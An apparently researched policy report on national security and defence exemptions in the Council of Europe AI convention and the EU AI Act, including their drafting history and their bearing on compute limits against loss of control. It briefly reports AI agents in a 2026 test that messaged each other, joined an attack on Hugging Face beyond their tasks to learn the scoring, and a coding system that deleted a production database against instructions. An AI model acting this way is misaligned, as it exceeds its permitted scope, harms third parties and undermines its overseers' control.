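# National security exemptions in AI treaties and laws, and what they show about states' willingness to bind themselves

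## What a national security exemption is, and the argument built on it

In July 2024 the European Union (EU) published its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, a binding law on AI systems sold or used in the EU. In September the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN General Assembly has also passed general, non-binding resolutions on AI. All of these texts exclude military AI, and the two European ones also exclude national security.

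A national security exemption is a clause that removes AI used or built for national security, defence or military purposes from all or part of a law or treaty. The boundary of national security is not settled. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work.

This line is even harder to maintain for AI because much of the technology is dual-use, so the same model can serve a bank and an air force. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, describe advanced AI as having gone from commercial software to a strategic national asset. A government that sees AI this way has a reason to exempt its own projects from rules that it accepts or imposes for others, which this report calls state self-exemption. It is harder to say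 whether the existing exemptions show how states would respond to much stricter rules that limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. That depends first on the kind of clause involved.

### Four kinds of clause

The bluntest exemption is the scope exclusion, which places a subject entirely outside a treaty or law. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), for example, excludes matters of national defence. If an army builds an AI system to select targets, nobody can ask under the convention whether the system was necessary or proportionate, though other international law still applies to the army.

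An exemption can also be a permission not to apply the rules. Under Article 3(2) of the same convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect its national security interests. If an intelligence service sorts intercepted messages with AI, for example, its government may choose whether to apply the convention to that work and does not breach the convention by declining. The permission comes with an understanding that the activity will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. In practice, a permission may differ little from an exclusion. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption and fear that states will use it to avoid their human rights obligations.

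Older human rights law mostly still applies to security work instead of exempting it, and the state has to justify each restriction. Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), known as the European Convention on Human Rights, protects private life and correspondence. A security service may open a suspect's letters only if the law provides for it and doing so is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security. The Council of Europe's *Articles 8-11*, a guide to these provisions, places "necessary" between indispensable and reasonable. The government has to show a pressing social need, and the interference has to be proportionate to its aim. The suspect can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights once the national courts have dealt with it.

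The fourth kind is the derogation, a temporary suspension of certain duties in an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention allows one in war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Some duties, such as the ban on torture, cannot be suspended. The state must tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why, and must report when the measures end. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* entry includes a notice from Ukraine in May 2026, after it had prolonged martial law by 90 days. Moldova wrote in April 2024 that its derogation had ended the previous December. Derogations can last for years, however, and Ukraine has sent renewals every few months since at least February 2024.

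For all four, it also matters who decides whether the conditions hold. Under a self-judging clause, the state that invokes it decides, with little or no outside review. The European Convention is not self-judging, since the court in Strasbourg makes the final decision, although it allows governments a "margin of appreciation", some room for their own judgement.

Both kinds of clause were still options when governments drafted the AI convention. In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, CINGO, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, wanted the text either to omit any mention of national security or to treat it only as a ground for necessary and proportionate restrictions. One of its reasons was that countries from outside Europe could join. France would still be bound by the European Convention on Human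 Rights if the AI treaty exempted national security, but Japan has never been a party to that convention, so for Japan the exemption removes a safeguard that the Strasbourg court does not replace.

### The state as regulator, buyer, user and developer

A state can be a regulator, buyer, user or developer of AI. As a regulator, it makes and enforces rules for others, mostly companies. As a buyer, it orders systems from suppliers. It is a user when a tax office or a signals intelligence agency runs a system, and a developer when a public laboratory trains a model or a contractor trains one at the state's direction.

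The AI convention deals with all of these. Each party has to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and has to address the risks that other private actors create, which is a regulator's job. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention (2024) counts public procurement and contracting among the activities of public authorities that the rules cover. It also lists the stages of an AI system's "lifecycle", from planning and design through model building, testing and deployment to retirement.

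An exemption can free the state from the rules in one role but leave it, or its suppliers, bound by them in another. Recital 24 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, deals with a system that a company sells for civilian purposes and an army then uses for military ones. The military use falls outside the Act "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it also covers military work done by a private contractor. The company's civilian sales remain under the Act, so its civilian product must still comply and the state still regulates it as a supplier.

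A clause could also do the reverse, exempting the use of AI in military operations but leaving a defence laboratory's training runs under the rules. How a state uses AI matters most for everyday harms such as a biased visa decision, but the danger discussed below depends more on how it develops AI.

### Loss of control, and limits meant to prevent it

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions that had come out of the widest consultations. The first is in the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks), and describes people losing the ability to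 "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second is in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at a summit in 2023, and requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

The two definitions differ greatly. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. That incident arguably meets the EU definition but plainly fails the other, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be, including human extinction.

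The narrower idea has some diplomatic standing. The latest edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), had an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member, although the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The report again treats loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it links the risk to systems that develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

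In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves) acted beyond their instructions while OpenAI was testing their skill at cybersecurity tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had begun to exchange messages, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The incident meets the broad definition because OpenAI clearly failed to direct its agents reliably, but it does not meet the narrow one, because the activity tailed off after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12.

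A loss-of-control limit is a rule that restricts AI development in order to prevent loss of control. Most detailed proposals limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do and proposes mechanisms to block any training run above a critical threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. The draft also forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to modify existing models, because many of them are freely available and cannot be recalled.

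A cap of this sort needs other measures to support it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit training above a threshold, monitor chips, track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work that raises general capabilities. Each state would carry out these measures at home and let others verify them, so that rivals could be confident of each other's compliance. States would act this early because it would be far easier to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

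Such a limit applies to whoever trains the model, whether a company or a defence ministry's laboratory, unless the text makes an exception. The harm it guards against also crosses borders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority, it endangers the security of every state.

### The self-exemption argument

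The self-exemption argument is that the exemptions in today's AI rules are evidence that states will not accept limits on their own AI development. It has five premises. The first three concern the texts and how governments came to adopt them, the fourth concerns motive, and the fifth is a forecast.

1. The main instruments exempt security AI. The AI Act does not apply to systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the opening of that provision still in place after the amendments of July 2026. The Council of Europe convention excludes defence and makes its application to national security optional. The UN's general resolutions confine themselves to the "non-military domain".

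2. States chose this freely. Nobody forced the exemptions on them, and they could have written something else. In the case of the convention, CINGO had put a narrower wording forward. In the case of the AI Act, as Verfassungsblog recounts, negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of their talks.

3. The exemptions cover development as well as use. A state may build and train a security system outside the rules, and not merely run one that somebody else has built within them. In the convention, the permission for national security extends to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and the lifecycle begins at the drawing board.

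4. The choice reveals an unwillingness to be bound. States left security AI out because they did not want rules on it, and not for some other reason, such as the limited powers of the body in which they were negotiating. A motive is not hard to suggest: Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments see in dual-use AI a means to military dominance.

5. The same unwillingness would extend to loss-of-control limits. A government that keeps human rights rules away from its military AI would also refuse a cap on training compute, even though the cap has a different purpose and would protect that government along with everyone else.

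The conclusion may mean that no state would accept such a limit, or only that the few states with leading AI programmes would refuse. Even the weaker version is a serious problem for a worldwide cap on training compute, because the cap would have to stop those states' training runs. They would either stay out of the treaty or join only if it contained a national security exemption.

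## The Council of Europe convention: security optional, defence excluded

The Council of Europe's AI convention was the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, so the text is a fair record of the rules a large group of governments would accept for their own AI.

The obligations they accepted are fairly modest. A party must take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information to contest the decision. Article 16 adds a duty to manage risks throughout a system's life and to consider whether some uses call for a ban. Much of the wording is soft ("seek to ensure", "as appropriate"), and according to the Council of Europe's explanatory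 report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. An agency covered by one of the exemptions therefore keeps its older human rights duties but avoids the new requirements for records, a complaints procedure, risk assessments and independent oversight.

All of the exemptions are in Article 3, on scope.

### Governments by default, companies by declaration

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party "shall apply this Convention" to what public authorities do with AI, and to what private actors do on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to include every public body from the supranational level to the municipal, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. A town council that uses AI to score benefit claims has to comply, and so does the contractor that runs the software for it.

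Other companies come under Article 3(1)(b), which is much looser. A party only has to "address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Under the explanatory report, administrative or even voluntary measures are enough, so a government need not pass any law. Babická and Giacomin object that neither the treaty nor the report makes clear what the other measures could be.

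A government must declare which route it takes. By October 2026 three signatories had declared theirs. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors in full, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

The governments that negotiated the convention for the most part bound themselves more tightly than companies, which does not fit a simple reading in which states regulate everyone except themselves. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities and those acting for them, leaving out other companies. Vladislava Stoyanova of Lund University, in an article on the convention, traces its treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

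Binding public bodies required little new from governments, because most of the convention's duties restate obligations they already had. A state that joins can exempt its security work, and its defence work is excluded automatically, but the state as a whole is not exempt.

### What Article 3(2) permits

Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe treaty, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Babická and Giacomin misquote the clause as covering the protection of "national interests". That would be a far wider exemption, since a government could call a trade dispute or the health of its chip industry a national interest.

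The French text, which is equally authentic, confirms that the national security exemption is optional. It reads "n'est pas tenue d'appliquer" (is not obliged to apply), whereas the research paragraph that follows reads "ne s'applique pas" (does not apply). The European Commission's (2025) proposal that the EU conclude the treaty obscures this distinction by describing national security activities as simply "excluded from the scope".

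Paragraph 32 of the explanatory report explains that the permission depends on the purpose of an activity, "regardless of the type of entities" that carry it out. It can therefore cover a software company that builds a threat-detection tool for a counter-intelligence service. It probably does not cover an intelligence service that uses AI to shortlist job applicants, unless the screening itself protects national security.

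For the same reason, the convention partly covers dual-use AI. The exception applies "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, so a system remains covered to the extent that its owner intends it for something else. Suppose an interior ministry buys one translation model and uses it both for asylum interviews and for monitoring a foreign spy ring. The ministry has to apply the convention to the interviews but may choose not to apply it to the monitoring. The convention also covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, but only as long as national security is not at stake, so a terrorism investigation could be either covered or exempt.

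Article 3(2) includes the understanding that exempt activities will still respect international law. According to the explanatory report, this means that security measures that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and must respect the essence of the right. They must also be necessary and proportionate where the state's other treaties require it. Because these tests come from those other treaties, a state that has accepted fewer of them faces fewer tests. The report is also only an aid to understanding, and its opening lines state that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

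A government that uses Article 3(2), for example to leave its intelligence services out of the convention, does not have to tell anyone. Under Article 3(1)(b), by contrast, a party must send the Council of Europe's Secretary General a declaration of its approach to private companies, which is passed on to the other governments. The periodic reports required by Article 24 cover only what parties have done under the two halves of Article 3(1). Article 36 lists the documents that the Secretary General must circulate and does not mention notices about the security permission, although its general entry for other communications would cover one that a government chose to send. These rules are looser than those of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which even a state that suspends rights in wartime must give notice and reasons.

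Outsiders would also struggle to test whether an activity concerned national security. Article 26 requires independent oversight of compliance with the convention's obligations, but a party has no such obligations for activities to which it does not apply the convention. If another government objected, Article 29 would let the two governments negotiate or discuss the dispute in the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of governments that follows up the treaty, but no court has a role. Article 3(2) will probably work much like a self-judging clause, although nothing in its text makes the party's own opinion decisive.

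### Research and defence

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", whether by governments, companies or universities. The exclusion does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, such as trying out face recognition on real commuters. According to the explanatory report, a system that comes out of excluded research must in principle comply with the convention once it is available, including in how its makers designed and developed it. Article 25(2) still requires governments to share information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

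Babická and Giacomin criticise this paragraph because it rules out an early check, so developers may build systems that violate human rights by design. It also affects the third premise of the self-exemption argument, that the exemptions cover development as well as use. This is true of the convention, but the convention normally doesn't cover a civilian laboratory's training run either, until the laboratory makes the model available. The convention is therefore weak evidence that states single out their own AI development for exemption.

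The defence exemption is the shortest. Article 3(4) reads, in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Parties don't have to choose or declare anything, and the paragraph contains no understanding about human rights. Paragraph 36 of the explanatory report adds only that international law still covers military AI, and that the drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty, which has the same sentence with "the Council of Europe" in place of "this Convention".

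The defence exclusion may have an innocent explanation, since its wording is borrowed from the Council of Europe's Statute, which gives the organisation no mandate for defence. Babická and Giacomin think this only partly justifies the exclusion. They read the Statute as keeping the Council of Europe out of military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations, but leaving it responsible for human rights wherever they are at stake. The European Convention on Human Rights supports this reading, since its rules on derogation in time of war would be pointless if human rights law did not apply to the military. They also point out that technology often starts in military programmes, where it is developed without regard to the convention, and later finds civilian uses, sometimes unexpectedly.

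Legal limits on the Council of Europe can explain the defence exclusion in Article 3(4), at least in part, but the national security exemption in Article 3(2) was a choice. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, insists that its powers over security matters are not limited. The European Court of Human Rights has judged security measures for decades.

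### How the security clause grew

The early drafts had no such clause. In June 2022 the chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where states negotiated the treaty, proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It excluded systems used for national defence. National security was one of several grounds on which a state could restrict a few procedural rights, such as the right to learn that an AI system had been involved in a decision and to have a human review it. Any restriction had to be set out in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The remaining duties had no security exception. They included a proposed ban on public authorities using AI and biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, which would have covered much intelligence work.

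The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January of that year, again excluded defence and again required restrictions on procedural rights to be necessary and proportionate. It replaced the list of grounds for such restrictions with "a legitimate public interest", so the restrictions clause no longer mentioned national security.

In July 2023, after the committee's first reading, the chair went further with the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose scope article excluded neither security nor defence. States could make exceptions to the treaty's principles for either purpose only where their domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. An official draft therefore covered military AI for a few months. This is limited evidence of what governments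 would accept, because an asterisk marked both passages as the chair's own proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed.

The next version, which came out of the second reading, shows the governments' views more clearly. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, restored the defence exclusion and offered four alternatives on national security. The table compares those alternatives with the text that states finally adopted.

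| Version | What a party may do | For which activities | Role of international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Leave the convention unapplied | Those "to protect essential national security interests" | A condition, along with respect for democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Leave the convention unapplied | Those that "seek to protect" an essential security interest | A condition |
| Option B | Take the measures "that it determines are necessary" | Those that protect national security interests | Measures must be consistent with it |
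| Option C | Restrict provisions of the convention | Those "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | A condition |
| Final text | Leave the convention unapplied | Those "related to the protection of" national security interests | An "understanding", along with respect for democratic institutions |

Option C offered the narrowest exemption, because a government would have had to show that the activity was necessary. Option B also had a necessity test but let the government concerned decide whether it was met, which is the classic form of a self-judging clause. Options A and A2 had no necessity test, though they confined the exemption to essential interests.

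The final text follows Option A but loosens it in three places. It drops the word "essential". It covers activities "related to" the protection of security, not just activities "to protect" it. And it merely records an understanding that exempt activities comply with international law, whereas Option A exempted them only "if" they complied. The last change matters if a state breaks human rights law in an exempt activity. Under Option A, the state would have lost the exemption, so the AI convention would have applied in addition to its other treaties. Under the final text, the state arguably keeps the exemption and is answerable only under those other treaties.

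The defence exclusion may also have widened. Every earlier version covered AI systems used for defence purposes, while the final one covers all "matters relating to" defence.

These changes were complete by March 2024, when the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, sent the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Parliamentary Assembly. The Committee adopted the treaty on 17 May with both clauses almost unchanged.

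### Who wanted which wording

Only potential parties to the convention could attend the drafting group that met before the committee's plenary meetings. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who attended several of the plenaries for the Assembly, complains that the group settled some compromises, particularly on scope, at the very end, leaving the plenary no time for meaningful analysis or debate. It is therefore hard to tell which government asked to remove the word "essential".

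The clearest account of pressure for an exemption comes from Babická and Giacomin. They report that the European Commission, which represented the EU in the talks, lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the EU's new AI Act. A recital in an EU document on EU Monitor also presents the convention's security exclusion alongside the one in the AI Act, and states that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties. The Commission thus had a reason of its own, which had little to do with any plan to build dangerous AI. It did not want to negotiate rules in an area that its member states reserve for themselves.

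The position of the United States and the other observer states is less certain. Babická and Giacomin link the American, British, Japanese and Israeli governments to the dispute over private companies but do not report where they stood on Article 3(2). (Britain, unlike the other three, is a member of the Council of Europe.) Campaigners did suspect Washington of wanting weaker rules for everyone. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, they urged the United States to take an exception where the treaty clashed with its own law, instead of asking every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". It is unclear from the quoted passage which safeguards they meant.

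Almost everybody outside the drafting group who took a public position on the security exemption opposed it. In March 2024, civil society organisations, academics and other experts called on negotiators in an open letter to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, wanted the treaty to apply equally to AI used for national security. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights accepted that there might be exemptions but wanted them to be "based on law and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". Many of these critics based their arguments on existing law. A 2023 paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had pointed out that the UN's two main human rights covenants treat security as a ground for limited restrictions, and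 that the discretion human rights law gives states is not a blanket exception.

Stop Killer Robots warned in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* that there would be a "huge regulatory gap" in the design, deployment and use of AI for defence and national security if neither the EU nor the Council of Europe covered it, even though some other rules would still apply.

The Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national parliamentarians from the negotiating states, made the most concrete counter-proposal. In its formal opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (PACE, 2024), the Assembly asked the ministers to delete Article 3(4) and rewrite Article 3(2) so that a party could restrict the convention's provisions only where an activity was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and complied with international law.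 This was close to Option C from the December draft, with defence added, so it would have brought military AI into the treaty subject to a necessity test. The Assembly passed the opinion on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, though most of its roughly 300 members did not vote. The ministers adopted neither amendment.

States had alternatives to the exemptions, which supports the claim that they chose them freely. Their own official draft of December 2023 included a necessity test, and the Assembly proposed one again in April. But it was governments and the Commission that preferred a broad exemption. Parliamentarians from the same countries voted for a narrower one with no votes against, so each state may not have had a single settled position.

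### Signatures and ratifications

The convention had not entered into force by October 2026, although several websites describe it as if it had. At that time the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. At least five signatories must ratify the convention before it can enter into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications were needed, including three from member states. The convention would then take effect after another three months or slightly more.

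Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are non-members: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The remaining signatory is the EU, and none of its member states has signed individually. China, which is also not a member and did not take part in the negotiations, could join only by invitation once the treaty is in force, and every existing party would have to agree.

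None of the declarations made so far concerns national security. Those of Norway, the EU and Ukraine deal with private companies, and the EU and Ukraine add statements about territory. Governments also cannot use a formal reservation to set out their position on security, because Article 34 allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states whose regions hold some of the relevant powers. No state has yet had to decide whether its intelligence services will follow the convention, and when one does, the public may not find out.

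## The EU AI Act: systems used exclusively for military or security purposes

Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the EU's AI Act is already in force, and regulators can fine those who break it. It is mainly a product safety law. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Most duties fall on "providers", who develop or commission AI and supply it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it in their work. A public authority can be either, so the Act binds a tax office or a police force much as it binds a company. It would also bind armies and intelligence services if Article 2(3) did not exclude their work.

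### What Article 2(3) excludes

The provision begins by excluding areas outside EU law from the Act and preserving member states' powers over national security, whatever "type of entity" a state entrusts with related tasks. This largely repeats the EU's founding treaties.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers an army's contractors as well as the army. In the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it applies only "where and in so far" as anyone markets, puts into service or uses a system for those purposes.

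The Act normally applies to a system abroad if people use its output in the EU. The provision's last clause exempts such a system if that use is exclusively for military or security purposes. An American system that analyses satellite images in Virginia for the German army is therefore exempt.

These exclusions are automatic, whereas Article 3(2) of the convention lets each state choose. A government that wanted the Act's standards to bind its intelligence service would have to write them into national law.

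Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on legal grounds, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It also gives policy reasons, namely that international law is a better framework than EU product law for AI in the use of lethal force, and that security work has its own operational needs. The EU's limited powers therefore explain only part of the exclusion, which the legislators also thought desirable.

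The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give the example of a company that sells a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, for both law enforcement and national security. The company must make that system comply with the Act. An intelligence agency may still use it to gather intelligence without following the Act's rules, but the police must follow them. The Act lets police identify people live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing an imminent attack, and only with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The guidelines also place the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and Frontex, under the Act.

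The Act can start to apply to a military system long after delivery. If an army lends its drone surveillance system to a rescue service looking for flood victims, the system falls within the Act under Recital 24, even if the civilian use is temporary. The rescue service, as the user, then has to ensure that the system complies, though it will probably know little about how the army's contractor trained the system.

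### How national security entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The member states' governments added national security when they negotiated the law in the Council of the EU (not the Council of Europe). Their drafts mentioned it from late 2021, while Slovenia was chairing the talks. ECNL (2022) pointed out that the Slovenian text's justification did not make clear whether the Act would cover systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell to armies, or whether military activities included peacekeeping as well as the use of lethal force. The final text exempts the companies' systems if their purpose is exclusively military, but does not define military activities.

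By December 2022 the governments had agreed on a broader exemption that covered military, defence and national security activities by any type of entity and did not require a system to serve those purposes exclusively. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military exclusion without adding national security. The final compromise included the governments' exemption for national security and for private contractors, but restored the word "exclusively" from the Commission's proposal. The first sentence of Recital 24 still omits it, as the governments' version did.

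Investigate Europe's January 2025 article *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* offers some evidence of who pushed for the national security exemption. Its reporters analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to people who had been present at the negotiations. They concluded that France, with support from other governments, had engineered amendments to the Act. They count national security exemptions among the results, although much of what they describe is police and border surveillance, for which the Act has separate exceptions.

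Governments knew of the objections. ENAR's open letter *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) reached them a week before a decisive negotiating session and urged them to regulate national security authorities along with the police and migration control.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, writing in Verfassungsblog, found that the exemption's wording is almost identical to that of an earlier clause in the governments' 2021 text for an ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law. She regards both clauses as a response to a judgment of the EU's highest court.

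### The conflict with the Court of Justice

In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications, partly for use by the security services. The Court rejected governments' argument that EU privacy law did not apply because national security was their own affair. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, the security exception covers only what a state does without involving private companies. Once a national law places obligations on companies in a field that the EU regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, the Court added that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

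Article 2(3) exempts private companies as well as state agencies. Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore departs from the Court's case law, which forms part of the EU's primary law and so ranks above the Act. If the Court agreed, it could confine the exemption to systems that governments build and run alone. The exemption would then cover few systems, because few security agencies have the money or staff to develop AI without industry.

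The argument is plausible but not conclusive. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments were trying to escape an EU law that otherwise applied to the companies. With the AI Act, EU legislators chose not to regulate these systems, and they have no general duty to regulate every product as far as their powers allow. The Court could accept the exclusion of these systems as a legislative choice and still read the reservation of competence narrowly. But the privacy directive in the 2020 case also excluded state security activities from its scope, and the Court still applied it to telecoms companies. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" makes it harder for the Court to do the same with the AI Act.

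The Court also defined national security as a state's primary interest in protecting its "essential functions" and "the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. According to the European Commission's guidelines, later judgments excluded road safety and the administration of justice from the definition.

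Public security protects many of the same interests as national security, so the Court distinguishes the two by the nature, seriousness and specific circumstances of the threat. A known plot to blow up a parliament would threaten national security, for example, while serious crime and the permanent risk of unrest, even grave unrest, are matters of public security. The Court also demands concrete evidence. According to Tech Policy Press, a state may order companies to retain everyone's data only in "sufficiently concrete" circumstances and for a limited period.

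This test suits a single surveillance order better than a product. A company has to know whether the Act applies before it sells a system, but a threat that counts as national security this year may be an ordinary police matter next year. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can make this distinction in advance. She also points out that an exempt system may still fall under EU data protection law, for instance if it uses personal data that internet providers collected.

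### How the Act covers loss of control

The Act's rules on general-purpose models bear most directly on loss of control. The Commission's first draft covered AI systems, and the Council and the Parliament later proposed the rules on general-purpose models, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

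That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier. A company may train a model above it but must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Fortune (2026) reported that when enforcement began, the Commission listed loss of control among those risks, along with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Recital 110 of the Act also mentions problems of control and models that train other models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and according to its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools may be decisive.

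The 2025 code of practice turns these duties into concrete steps for the companies that sign it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a commitment to "only proceed" with developing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission by other means that they comply with these duties.

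For a commercial model, the duties start well before release. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities. The company must estimate the training compute in advance and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be long before training ends. This early notice would also be useful under an international limit on training compute. But the company assesses its own risks and, at least initially, decides whether they are acceptable.

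### Whether the exemption reaches models

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" used exclusively for military or security purposes but does not mention models, which the Act treats as distinct from systems. Under Recital 97, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The research exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that sells a bare model to an army therefore cannot rely on the military exclusion.

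A court might not read the provision so literally. The exclusion dates from a draft without any rules on general-purpose models, so the omission of models may be an oversight. Exempting a military system from the Act while regulating the model inside it would also be odd. The start of Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security, is not limited to systems. A government could argue that inspecting the model behind its missile defences would affect those powers, even if the rest of the provision covers only systems.

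However, the question may never arise for a state's own models. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, which means supplying them there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". This includes free supply and supply by a public authority, provided the activity is commercial. A defence ministry that trains a model and keeps it has not obviously supplied it to a market.

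Companies also keep some models for internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and a company could use a model only to build better models and never sell it. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers such internal use, but argues that it usually does, because companies build their internal models into systems with tools and permissions and put those systems into service for their own staff. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

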